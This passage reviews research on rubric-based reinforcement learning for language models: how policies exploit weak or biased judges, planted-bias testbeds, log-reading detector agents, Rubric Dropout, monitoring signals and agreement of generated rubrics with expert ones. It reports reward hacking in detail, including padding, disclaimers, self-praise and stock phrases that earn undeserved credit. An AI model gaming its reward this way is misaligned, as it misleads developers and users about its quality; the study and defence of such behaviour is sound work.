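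The researchers chose the two training judges by comparing each candidate's verdicts on the untrained policy's responses with the panel's majority verdicts. "Undeserved credit" is the share of all verdicts in which the candidate accepts a criterion that the panel's majority rejects.

| Candidate judge | Medicine: agreement (%) | Medicine: undeserved credit (%) | Science: agreement (%) | Science: undeserved credit (%) |
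|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 4.4 | 93.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong judge) | 92.1 | 4.8 | 92.1 | 5.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 5.0 | 90.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak judge) | 82.9 | 10.3 | 75.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 37.1 | 67.5 | 31.0 |

The panel is an imperfect standard. On a separate set of responses graded by medical and science experts, its members had F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.81, averaged over met and unmet criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.80, so either could be right when it and the panel disagree. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science, so its disagreements with the panel are better evidence of its own mistakes.

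The main measure, the exploitation rate, compares checkpoints 25 training steps apart on 300 test requests. It takes the criteria that the training judge credits now but did not credit at the previous checkpoint, and calculates what share of their weight all three panel models reject:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, c_k\, u_k}{\sum_k w_k\, c_k}$$

The sums cover every criterion $k$ of every test request, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. At checkpoint $t$, $c_k$ is 1 if the training judge newly credits the criterion and 0 otherwise, and $u_k$ is 1 if all three panel models reject it and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge newly credits a response to the grandparents' request for correctness (weight 5), plain words (3) and an everyday comparison (2). If the whole panel rejects only the credit for plain words, the rate for this request is 3/10, or 30%.

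With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. More capable policies were no less likely to exploit the weak judge. When policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained on the medical requests, their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

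The exploitation rates are much higher than the error rates in the table, partly because they cover only criteria whose verdict has just changed, where judging mistakes are probably concentrated. The exploitation rate can also rise just because real improvements become rarer, so the reward curves are needed to rule that out as the whole explanation. In the weak judge's medical run, the reward based on the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds because all three panel models must reject a criterion, but the rates are lower bounds only if the panel's unanimous rejections are correct.

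HealthBench gave a further check on the medical runs, with GPT-4.1 grading 1,000 conversations against physicians' rubrics.

| Training step | Weak judge: HealthBench (%) | Strong judge: HealthBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 300 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

Training with the weak judge improved the policy until step 200, then reversed about a fifth of that gain (the paper's text gives 25%, but its scores imply 19%). The policy still finished well above the untrained model. The policy trained with the strong judge levelled off at a higher score.

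### Three ways to earn credit without meeting a criterion

The researchers collected all 53,447 undeserved credits from the four runs. GPT-5.4 described why each one happened, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into categories.

In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. For example, a criterion might require an explanation of what a block is and how blocks are linked, and the response might explain only what a block is. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the response never stated. A response that calls blockchain "very secure" might get credit for explaining why tampering is difficult. In the remaining 29.4%, the response was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. For example, it might make a general remark about banks when the criterion required an explanation of why no single bank keeps the record.

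These shares hardly changed during training or between subjects. They were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many such errors. As training went on, the policies apparently wrote more of the kinds of response that the judges already tended to overrate, rather than finding new ways to exploit them.

The most common error is a reason to split compound criteria before training. RLCF's added requirement, for example, is compound because it covers both relevance and tone. Giving the judge one criterion per call may help less, since doing so on the expert-graded medical responses changed agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 points.

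### A warning signal that needs no judge

Running three expensive judges at every checkpoint is impractical for many developers, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal they call the self-internalization gap, which is calculated from the policy's own probabilities.

They put the rubric in the policy's system prompt and sample ten responses to each test request. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each response with the rubric in the prompt and without it. If $\ell^{\text{with}}$ and $\ell^{\text{without}}$ are the average log-probabilities per token of response $o_{i,j}$, the gap over $n$ requests with $K$ responses each is

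$$\Delta = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left[\ell^{\text{without}}(o_{i,j}) - \ell^{\text{with}}(o_{i,j})\right]$$

The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy becomes more likely to write, without the rubric in its prompt, what it would write with the rubric included.

In each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, although the training reward was still rising. In the medical runs with that judge, stopping at the gap's peak would have left the panel's reward at most 0.13% below its best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for stopping at the training reward's peak. The difference was small because the panel's reward mostly levelled off instead of collapsing.

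This signal works only if the responses written with the rubric are good, and in these runs they were. The panel gave the untrained policy 0.75 on medical requests when the rubric was in its prompt, and 0.25 when it wasn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The policy could already write most of what the rubrics required, but it couldn't tell from the request alone which facts the rubric would list. Because the signal uses the rubric as the target, it can't show that the rubric itself is a poor guide.

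### Higher rubric scores and worse responses

The second experiment tested whether a better judge is enough. The researchers compared the original model's responses to 500 requests with the final responses of the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of requests when it judged with the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

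| Rating without a rubric (1 to 7) | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average response had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. All three judges rated the trained model as more complete but worse overall. Across the four runs, the overall rating fell less when the training judge was stronger. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

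The likely cause is what the rubrics reward. In an analysis of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the total weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% was for correctness or for leaving something out. During training, the share of "include" criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Disclaimers rose fastest, from 25.6% to 60.4%. It is easier to list facts worth mentioning than all the ways an answer can be padded, misleading or off the point. *RubricBench* found that generated rubrics also leave out many important requirements, so the policy gets no reward for meeting them.

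The judges' instructions may exaggerate the drop in quality. Judges working "without a rubric" didn't have the criteria for that request, but they still had general instructions to pay special attention to correctness and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes. The correctness score also depends on the number of false claims, and five or more earn the lowest score, so a long response can score lower than a short one even if the same proportion of its claims are false. When the researchers compared checkpoints on the same request, responses that met more "include" criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but not a higher proportion of false ones (−0.01).

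The effect was also much weaker on HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to correctness and avoiding faults. When judging without the rubrics, the panel preferred the original model in 57% of the conversations where both kinds of judging had a clear winner, and the panel's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 31.6% over the same training, so a benchmark that uses rubrics can also fail to reveal this problem.

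The evidence about judges is stronger than the evidence about rubrics. The runs with weak and strong judges differed only in the judge, so they form a controlled experiment, although each configuration ran only once. The link between "include" criteria, length and lower quality is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They did not train a policy on rubrics that give more weight to avoiding faults, which would test the link directly.

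### Planting known biases in a judge

A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to say which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL in which they add a known bias to the reward. One judge scores the response against the rubric from 0 to 1. A second judge checks for one irrelevant feature, and the training reward rises by 0.5 if the feature is present. The first judge's score alone is the clean reward.

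The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of requests, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct, with four biases for each. They counted exploitation as starting once the training reward had diverged from the clean reward and the feature favored by the bias was common in high-scoring responses. Exploitation occurred in six of the eight settings.

| Requests | What earned the bonus | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Step at which exploitation began |
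|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm or polite closing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words, such as "feel free" | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words, such as "empower" | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio measures whether the feature appeared more often in good responses (above 1) or in bad ones (below 1) early in training. Within each set of requests, the policy found a bias sooner if the feature already tended to appear in good responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training then reinforces the feature along with the quality of the responses. They report that this pattern held with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. But at those two sizes they tested only one setting from each set of requests, and both times the policy exploited the setting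 with the lower ratio first. The ratio is therefore at best a rough guide to how soon a policy will find a bias, especially between different kinds of request.

In the two settings without exploitation, a warm closing on VerInstruct and a fixed format on HealthBench, the policy may rarely have produced the feature and so rarely received the bonus. A judge can therefore have a serious bias that causes problems only in a longer training run.

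Exploitation also reduced the policies' abilities. On the instruction-following benchmark IFBench, the policy trained on VerInstruct without a planted bias scored 33.3%, and those trained with one scored between 23.7% and 27.3%. On HealthBench, the figures were 47.4% without a bias and 36.1% to 44.4% with one. Arena-Hard was a poor detector of exploitation, since the VerInstruct policy that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, above the 8.5 of the policy trained without a bias, perhaps because the benchmark's judge model also gives higher scores to self-praise.

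A bonus of 0.5 for a single phrase is probably much larger than most real biases, so these experiments are better evidence of how exploitation develops than of how often it happens. The clean reward also comes from a model. Two of the researchers checked it by hand on a small sample, and their scores differed from it by 0.095 on average.

### Finding exploitation in training logs

The researchers knew when exploitation had begun in CHERRL, so they could test whether a detector would find it without access to the clean reward. Their detector is a language-model agent that reads the requests, responses, rubrics and training scores from different steps. It compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about a suspicious feature, counts how often that feature appears, and narrows down when it became common.

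The better version of the agent detected exploitation in all six runs. It dated the exploitation to within 20 steps on average and cost about five cents per run. General coding agents also detected it in all six but usually dated it less accurately. A simpler monitor, which read three responses at each of 16 steps and judged each step separately, missed it in three of the six, and giving the monitor the scores didn't help. A warm closing, for example, becomes suspicious only when nearly every response has one and earlier responses didn't.

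The agent was better at identifying when exploitation began than at identifying its cause. In the HealthBench run that rewarded warm closings, it wrongly attributed the exploitation to padding the response with comments about itself. All six test runs contained exploitation, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm in a run without it.

### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

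Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to make exploitation less profitable. At every training step, their method leaves out a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three. With $m_k = 1$ for a criterion that stays in and 0 for one that is left out, and with weights $w_k$ and verdicts $z_k$ as before, the reward is

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

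All responses to a request are scored on the same criteria at a given step, so GRPO can still compare them fairly.

Averaged over many steps, this doesn't change which responses the reward favours. It makes the reward less steady for a response whose advantage depends on one criterion. Let $\delta_k$ be the difference between a response's verdict on criterion $k$ and the group's average verdict. If each criterion is left out independently with probability $f$, the variance that this adds to the response's weighted score is

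$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Suppose one response leads its group by meeting a single criterion of weight 4, and another leads by meeting four criteria of weight 1, with the same $\delta_k$ for each criterion. Their leads on the full rubric are equal, but the first has four times the variance. A template that satisfies one generic criterion, such as "well organized", should therefore be harder to learn than improvement across several criteria. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation only as an intuition.

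They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, scored the policy on requests and rubrics from outside the training data. With the full rubric, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. These are Claude's scores for that model:

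| Criteria left out at each step | Medicine: best (%) | Medicine: steps 400–600 (%) | Science: best (%) | Science: steps 400–600 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Rubric Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the model trained on half the criteria lost 16.4 points between its peak and step 600, compared with 21.5 for the model trained on the full rubric. Keeping the full-rubric model's best checkpoint, at 67.5%, would have worked far better than using dropout and training to the end. Dropout is most useful to a developer who can't check often enough to find the peak.

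The medical gains may be partly noise. The researchers report that leaving out half the criteria raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 3.0 points, from 23.2% with the full rubric. But they ran that configuration twice, and the other run scored 23.1%, which would mean no gain. The larger model's 7-point gain in science is harder to dismiss, although it too comes from one run.

In medicine, leaving out 60% of the criteria scored slightly worse than leaving out none, presumably because too little of the rubric remained. POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria that currently separate the responses, scored lowest, at 27.0%. The researchers suspect that it adds pressure on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit. They used a simplified version, so this is only weak evidence against POW3R.

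Rubrics often state the same requirement twice, so if dropout removes one copy, the other still rewards the same shortcut. If dropout removes each criterion independently half the time, both copies disappear only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together, so both disappear half the time. It improved on ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain, for the 4-billion-parameter medical model, was measured against the weaker of two ordinary dropout runs. Against the stronger one, the same Block Dropout run would have been slightly behind.

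At any step, the method can also leave out a very important criterion, such as the safe dose in the bicarbonate example. Yang and colleagues mention protecting such criteria as a possible extension, which seems sensible for any request where one failure makes the response dangerous.

### A falling score is a different problem

A small run in *Autorubric* shows that a policy's scores from the training judge can also fall during training. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 50 steps on 321 single requests from AdvancedIF, with Gemini 3 Flash judging responses against each request's human-written rubric. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell to 0.698 in the fifth. On 81 requests kept out of training, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at step 25, then fell to 0.629 by step 45.

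If the policy had been exploiting the judge, that judge's score should have stayed high. Unstable training more likely explains the score's fall, though the run can't confirm it. The randomness of the policy's output (its entropy) fell from 1.0 to 0.3. The policy's measured distance from the original model stayed tiny throughout, so a developer watching only that number would not have noticed anything wrong.

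The gain at step 25 is also uncertain. The researchers chose that checkpoint because it scored best on the same 81 requests. When GPT-5.4-mini judged new responses from the original model and the step-25 model, the gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023 and was no longer statistically significant.

### What to monitor during training

No single signal covers all of these problems.

| Signal | What it detects | What it misses |
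|---|---|---|
| Training judge's score on held-out requests | Unstable training and ordinary overfitting | Exploitation of that judge |
| Stronger judge with the same rubrics | Credit that the training judge gives wrongly | Faults no criterion covers, and errors both judges make |
| Self-internalization gap | Roughly when the stronger judges' score peaks | Faults in the rubric, and which criteria the policy exploits |
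| Strong judges comparing responses with the original model's, without the rubrics | Padding, digressions and false claims | Specific requirements the judges don't think of; results also depend on their instructions |
| Response length, entropy and share of responses cut off at the length limit | Padding and repeated templates, at almost no cost | False claims in responses of normal length |
| Agent that compares logs from different steps | Phrases and formats that spread over time | Probably subtler faults; its false-alarm rate is unknown |

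Growing response length is a good reason to inspect a training run but a poor reason to stop it. In the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, responses became 4.1 times as long with the weak judge and 2.8 times as long with the strong one, but the HealthBench score in the strong-judge run was still improving for most of that time. A rising share of cut-off responses is more clearly bad. Yang and colleagues found that every response late in the science run with the full rubric reached the length limit.

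A stronger judge is affordable if it scores only a sample. Five passes through 12,500 medical requests, with 16 responses to each, produce about a million responses to judge. Using the stronger judge to check one response to each of 300 requests every 25 training steps adds about 5,700 judgments. If each of those costs 20 times as much, the total cost of judging would rise by roughly 11%. Judging a few hundred of the same responses again without the rubrics would cost little more.

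The right fix depends on which signals disagree. If the training judge's score rises while the stronger judge's falls on the same rubrics, the developer should return to an earlier checkpoint and either use a better judge or split the criteria the current one gets wrong. If the stronger judge's rubric score also rises but the responses look worse when judged without the rubrics, a better judge won't solve the problem. The developer has to add criteria against padding and false claims, or give the existing ones more weight, and confirm in a short run that the policy doesn't just learn to say less.

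## How well the scores agree with independent human judges

A stronger model can catch many of the training judge's mistakes, but confirming that a higher rubric reward means a better response requires human judges. Researchers have compared rubric scores with human judgments in three ways, and a rubric can do well in one and badly in another.

### Three meanings of agreement

In the simplest comparison, people pick the better of two responses, and researchers check whether that response also gets the higher rubric score. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs where it does.

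Researchers can also score several responses to one request with both a generated rubric and a human-written one, then compare the two rankings. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If there are $n$ responses without ties, and $d_i$ is the difference between response $i$'s two ranks, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones, and −1 for reversed ones. If two rubrics rank four responses identically except for swapping the top two, the correlation is 0.8.

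Both measures use fixed responses, but training changes the responses. The third comparison, called transfer, therefore measures how much a response's score on the human-written rubric rises when the response is changed to score higher on the generated rubric.

Which rubric generator does better can depend on the measure. Tkachenko and colleagues tested two trained generators, OpenRubrics and QSRG, that were given only the request. On RubricBench, OpenRubrics picked the preferred response more often (57.5% against 52.9%, ignoring pairs with nearly equal scores). But QSRG's rankings were closer to the experts' on three of four other benchmarks. On legal and financial questions, for example, its correlation was 0.226, against 0.071 for OpenRubrics. The benchmarks contain different requests, which may explain part of the reversal.

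The choice of human judges also matters. When non-experts redid 367 judgments that experts had made on professional tasks, they agreed with the experts 64.0% of the time, while GPT-5 mini agreed 72.5% of the time. A rubric score for a finance report may therefore be right even if a non-expert disagrees with it.

### Choosing between an answer and a damaged copy

Gunjal and colleagues measured preference accuracy on 3,027 pairs of answers to HealthBench prompts. Clinicians had approved the preferred answer in each pair. OpenAI's o3 created the rejected answer by editing the approved one to make it worse but still plausible. It might remove a safety warning, replace specific advice with a generality, or make the tone dismissive. People then checked that each edited answer was worse in at least one respect.

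Judge models of various sizes rated every answer from 1 to 10, with and without a rubric. The rubric made every judge more accurate and helped the smaller ones most. Rubrics written without a reference answer also helped, but less.

This test probably overstates the benefit of rubrics. The edits often remove specific details or make them vaguer, and those details are what rubrics list. Each rubric was presumably based on the same approved answer that the test counts as preferred, so it would have listed some points that the damaged copy had lost. The test also counts ties as errors. A judge without a rubric could easily give 8 to both an answer and a lightly damaged copy, so part of the improvement may come from breaking ties.

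The result is good evidence that rubrics help a judge notice damage to an answer, but weaker evidence that they help it choose between two independently written answers, where one might be warmer and the other more complete. On the difficult pairs in *RubricBench*, judges were more than 20 points less accurate with generated rubrics than with human-written ones.

An approved answer also may not score well on an expert rubric. Tkachenko and colleagues found that the physicians' answers in HealthBench don't score highly on the benchmark's own rubrics. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* compared these answers with deliberately poor ones, which a model wrote to satisfy the rubric for an unrelated question. The physician's answer scored higher on the expert rubric only about 60% of the time.

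Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies with four of the judges, which shows whether the rubric's benefit carried over.

| Judge during training | Policy's score without rubrics (%) | Policy's score with rubrics (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 22.0 | 26.7 | 4.7 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 24.9 | 25.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 25.4 | 26.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3 | 27.9 | 2.6 |

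The smallest judge benefited most, as in the test on pairs, but the next smallest hardly benefited. The researchers describe the scores as more tightly clustered with rubrics, although the difference is small (a span of 2.9 points, compared with 3.4 without).

People's overall judgments also cover qualities that are hard to put in a rubric. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tests AI agents on open scientific problems, using rubrics written before the scientists saw any AI-written papers. These rubrics matched the scientists' later judgments well on the conditions the rubrics covered, but less well on scientific merit. One scientist complained that a paper didn't walk readers through its findings, a problem no criterion covered.

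### RLCF and the accuracy puzzle

RewardBench, the benchmark on which RLCF's checklists trailed the Skywork reward model, consists of pairs in which one response is known to be better. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* gives these accuracies:

| What scored the responses | Hard chat (%) | Safety (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |
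| ArmoRM reward model | 76.8 | 90.5 | 97.3 |
| Judge with a checklist | 80.7 | 71.4 | 88.5 |

The checklists beat ArmoRM on hard chat but did much worse on safety. A checklist drawn from a harmful request may mostly describe how to fulfil it. The researchers say that RLCF is not a substitute for safety training.

Skywork predicted preferences better than the checklists did, yet only the checklists improved the policy on all five benchmarks. Similar results are common enough that *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) refers to a "proxy gap" between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it trains. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce better policies.

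*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports results for eight reward models whose accuracy on the original RewardBench ranged from 76.2% to 85.9%. The policies trained with them scored between 59.5 and 60.7, so a difference of nearly ten points in accuracy brought no visible benefit. The least accurate reward model produced the best policy, but the policies' scores are so close that their order may be noise.

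One explanation could be that accuracy gives full credit when a judge makes the correct choice for a bad reason. In *R-Align* (2026), accuracy correlated only weakly with policy performance. A measure that also accounted for the judge's reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with policy performance on one benchmark. This fits RLCF's results, because a checklist limits the reasons for which a response can win.

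The RewardBench test may also have underestimated RLCF. It used direct checklists, which are written from the request alone, whereas the main training run used checklists based on candidate responses. But this can't be the whole explanation, because even training on direct checklists produced a policy that beat Skywork's on InFoBench and FollowBench.

RewardBench counts every pair, while RLCF trained only on the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on a checklist item, so a scorer could be unreliable on close pairs and still give good training data. The researchers didn't measure accuracy on the pairs they kept.

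The choice of benchmarks probably explains much of the rest. Skywork did best on the two that compare whole responses, as RewardBench does. On one of them, Arena-Hard, the three trained policies ranked in the same order as their scorers had on hard chat. Three scorers are too few to establish a pattern, but preference accuracy seems to predict what people will prefer better than it predicts whether a policy will follow every instruction.

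### Ranking responses as a human rubric does

*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* describes an early comparison of generated and human-written criteria, made for TICK, a checklist method from 2024. TICK's developers compared the wording and number of items in the two kinds of checklist. They also scored responses from the model Command-R+ with each kind and calculated the correlation between the scores.

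*Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied both kinds of comparison to a harder task, judging whether an AI agent has reproduced a research paper's experiments. Experts need a long time to write a rubric for each paper, which limits the size of benchmarks such as PaperBench. Hong and colleagues tried four ways of generating the rubrics with two models. For each paper, they scored about five code repositories with the generated and human rubrics, calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, and averaged the correlations over papers.

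The augmented versions of the procedure agreed much better with the scores from the human rubrics, and the best came close to the human baseline. Their criteria became only modestly more similar to the human ones. Two rubrics can therefore give similar scores while checking different things, at least on the repositories tested.

Hong and colleagues also found that generated rubrics were often too fine-grained, too generous and poorly adapted to the paper's field. Raising every score by the same amount doesn't affect the correlation or GRPO, but generosity becomes a problem if so many responses get the maximum score that the differences between them disappear.

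With only five repositories, the correlation for a single paper means little, because two unrelated rankings of five items correlate at 0.9 or higher about once in 24 times. Even with eight responses, a few criteria can change the result a lot. One request in Tkachenko and colleagues' tests is about a friend whose throat is swelling after eating peanuts. The first rubric's ranking correlated at 0.613 with the physicians'. Adding four criteria, including one against inventing a medical history, lowered the correlation to 0.420. Removing criteria that an evasive response could meet, such as one against reassuring the user, then raised it to 0.925.

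Averages over many requests are more reliable, and they show moderate agreement, at 0.428 for Rubricon's final rubrics and at most 0.545 for those of Dhole and Agichtein, who compared responses to different questions. But the average also depends on which responses the researchers choose. If half of them get the basic facts wrong, any rubric that checks those facts will rank the set fairly well, whether or not it could help improve the best response.

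### Editing a response and scoring it again

In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, from October 2026, Skalnes, Price and colleagues measure transfer directly. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. A response model answers a request, and a generator writes a rubric from the request alone.
2. A judge scores the answer with the generated rubric and an expert's rubric.
3. The response model edits its answer as little as possible so that it passes every criterion in one of the rubrics. In a separate test, it edits the answer to fail every criterion.
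4. The judge scores the edited answer with the other rubric.
5. The researchers count how many of that rubric's criteria changed in the expected direction, subtract any that changed the other way, and divide by the number that could have changed.

Suppose the edits target the generated rubric. For request $i$, let $m_i$ be the number of expert criteria that the original answer meets, $u_i$ the number it doesn't meet, and $m_i^{+}$ and $m_i^{-}$ the numbers met after the edits to pass and to fail. The two results are

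$$Q^{+} = \frac{\sum_i (m_i^{+} - m_i)}{\sum_i u_i} \qquad\qquad Q^{-} = \frac{\sum_i (m_i - m_i^{-})}{\sum_i m_i}$$

$Q^{+}$ is the share of unmet expert criteria gained, and $Q^{-}$ is the share of met ones lost.

As a small example, suppose a generated rubric for the grandparents' request requires a correct explanation, plain words, a mention of Bitcoin and a practical use. The original answer meets the first two. An expert's rubric has five criteria:

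| Expert criterion | Original answer | Edited to pass the generated rubric | Edited to fail the generated rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains blockchain correctly | met | met | not met |
| Uses plain words | met | met | not met |
| Says that no single bank keeps the record | met | met | met |
| Makes an everyday comparison | not met | not met | not met |
| Stays under 200 words | not met | not met | not met |

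To pass the generated rubric, the model adds a sentence about Bitcoin and another about tracking shipments. Neither helps meet the two unmet expert criteria, so $Q^{+}$ is 0 out of 2. To fail the generated rubric, the model has to make the explanation wrong and use jargon. The answer then fails two of the three expert criteria it had met, so $Q^{-}$ is 67%.

### Damage transfers better than improvement

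Skalnes and colleagues used 105 HealthBench requests, 15 from each of the benchmark's seven themes. GPT-5.6-Terra wrote and edited the answers, and Gemini 3.8 Flash judged them. The generators were Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

| Edit | Effect on the other rubric |
|---|---|
| Pass every generated criterion | Gain of 11% of the unmet expert criteria with Opus 5's rubrics; no significant gain with the other two |
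| Fail every generated criterion | Loss of 55% to 70% of the met expert criteria |
| Pass every expert criterion | Significant gain only on Qwen's rubrics |
| Fail every expert criterion | Loss of 40% to 65% of the met generated criteria |

The older measures did not show this asymmetry. All three generators had middling scores on them, between 0.3 and 0.75. The rank correlation for Opus 5's rubrics was only 0.06 higher than for Qwen's, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.15. In the edit test, Opus 5's advantage as a target for improvement was 11 percentage points, with an interval from 4 to 17.

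This is probably because generated and expert rubrics agree more on the basics than on what would make a good answer better. GPT-5.6-Terra usually gets the basics right, so the generated criteria it already meets tend to be ones that also appear in the expert rubrics. A model rated each generated criterion from 0 to 9 on how closely it resembled the nearest expert criterion. The ratings averaged about 4.5 for criteria the original answers met and 3.5 for those they didn't.

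The edits also differed in size, which probably exaggerates the asymmetry. Edits made to pass a generated rubric changed 78 words on average, while edits made to fail one changed 339. The paper's word counts imply that passing required fixing about three criteria and failing required breaking about nine.

The researchers also tested smaller changes by editing answers to change the result on one generated criterion at a time. When an edit made an answer pass a criterion it had failed, no expert criterion improved in 82% to 87% of cases. When an edit made an answer fail a criterion it had passed, no expert criterion got worse in 47% to 57% of cases. The asymmetry therefore remains with single criteria, although the two kinds of edit also differed in size, at 29 and 63 words respectively.

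### A training target or an alarm

If these results carry over to training, a policy as strong as GPT-5.6-Terra could learn to satisfy generated rubrics completely while improving little by expert standards. In the reverse test, when the answers improved by expert standards, their scores on most of the generated rubrics did not rise significantly, so a policy that made such an improvement would receive little or no reward for it.

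Generated rubrics look more useful for detecting a decline. A developer could score a fixed set of requests after each change to a model or its system prompt and investigate any large drop in the score. A single newly failed criterion would be weak evidence of a decline, since about half of such failures had no effect on the expert score.

The best rubric generator also depends on the purpose. Opus 5's rubrics were the best target for improvement, but DeepSeek's were significantly better at detecting answers that failed the expert rubric. For those answers, the share of criteria met fell about 10 percentage points more on DeepSeek's rubrics than on either of the other generators'.

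This evidence is limited in several ways. The study covers only health requests and leaves out HealthBench's hardest ones. The generators had no reference answers or sample responses, which improved rubrics in other studies. Skalnes and colleagues also counted all criteria equally, whether vital or trivial. They found the same asymmetry with most other response models, but not with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20. Most importantly, they edited answers and did not train a policy.

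### How generated rubrics can still improve a policy

Results from training experiments are more favourable. Gunjal and colleagues found that, even without reference answers, a policy trained with generated rubrics scored well above one trained on plain ratings when both were graded on physicians' rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues have since obtained a similar result with a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. Training it on Rubricon's rubrics raised its score on physicians' rubrics for 500 held-out requests from about 0.61 to 0.74, a relative gain of 20.5%.

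The difference is smaller than it first appears, because the studies use different units. The expert rubrics had roughly ten criteria per request, and GPT-5.6-Terra's answers failed about four of them. Meeting 11% of those failed criteria therefore raises the share met by about four percentage points. In RaR's experiment, replacing plain ratings with rubrics generated without references added 8.1 points. The scoring methods differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but a gain of a few points in one study is compatible with a larger gain in the other.

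A weak policy also has more basic skills to learn. RaR started with Qwen2.5-7B, which presumably failed many criteria found in both kinds of rubric. Improvement on generated rubrics would then transfer well at first and less as the policy got better. But Qwen3.5-9B started out fairly good and still improved substantially, so the starting level is probably not the whole explanation.

Editing and training also change answers differently. The editing model is given the rubric and makes the smallest change that satisfies it, such as adding a sentence about a missing fact. A policy in training isn't given the rubric and has to learn habits that raise its score across thousands of requests. For example, if many rubrics reward asking about symptoms, the policy may learn to ask about them in general, including on requests where only the expert's rubric requires it. Minimal edits can't generalise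 this way, so results from them may understate what training can achieve.

The generators also had different information. Tkachenko and colleagues gave theirs sample responses and physicians' answers, while Skalnes and colleagues gave theirs only the conversation. RaR's rubrics still worked without references, so extra information isn't essential, but it may explain part of the larger gains.

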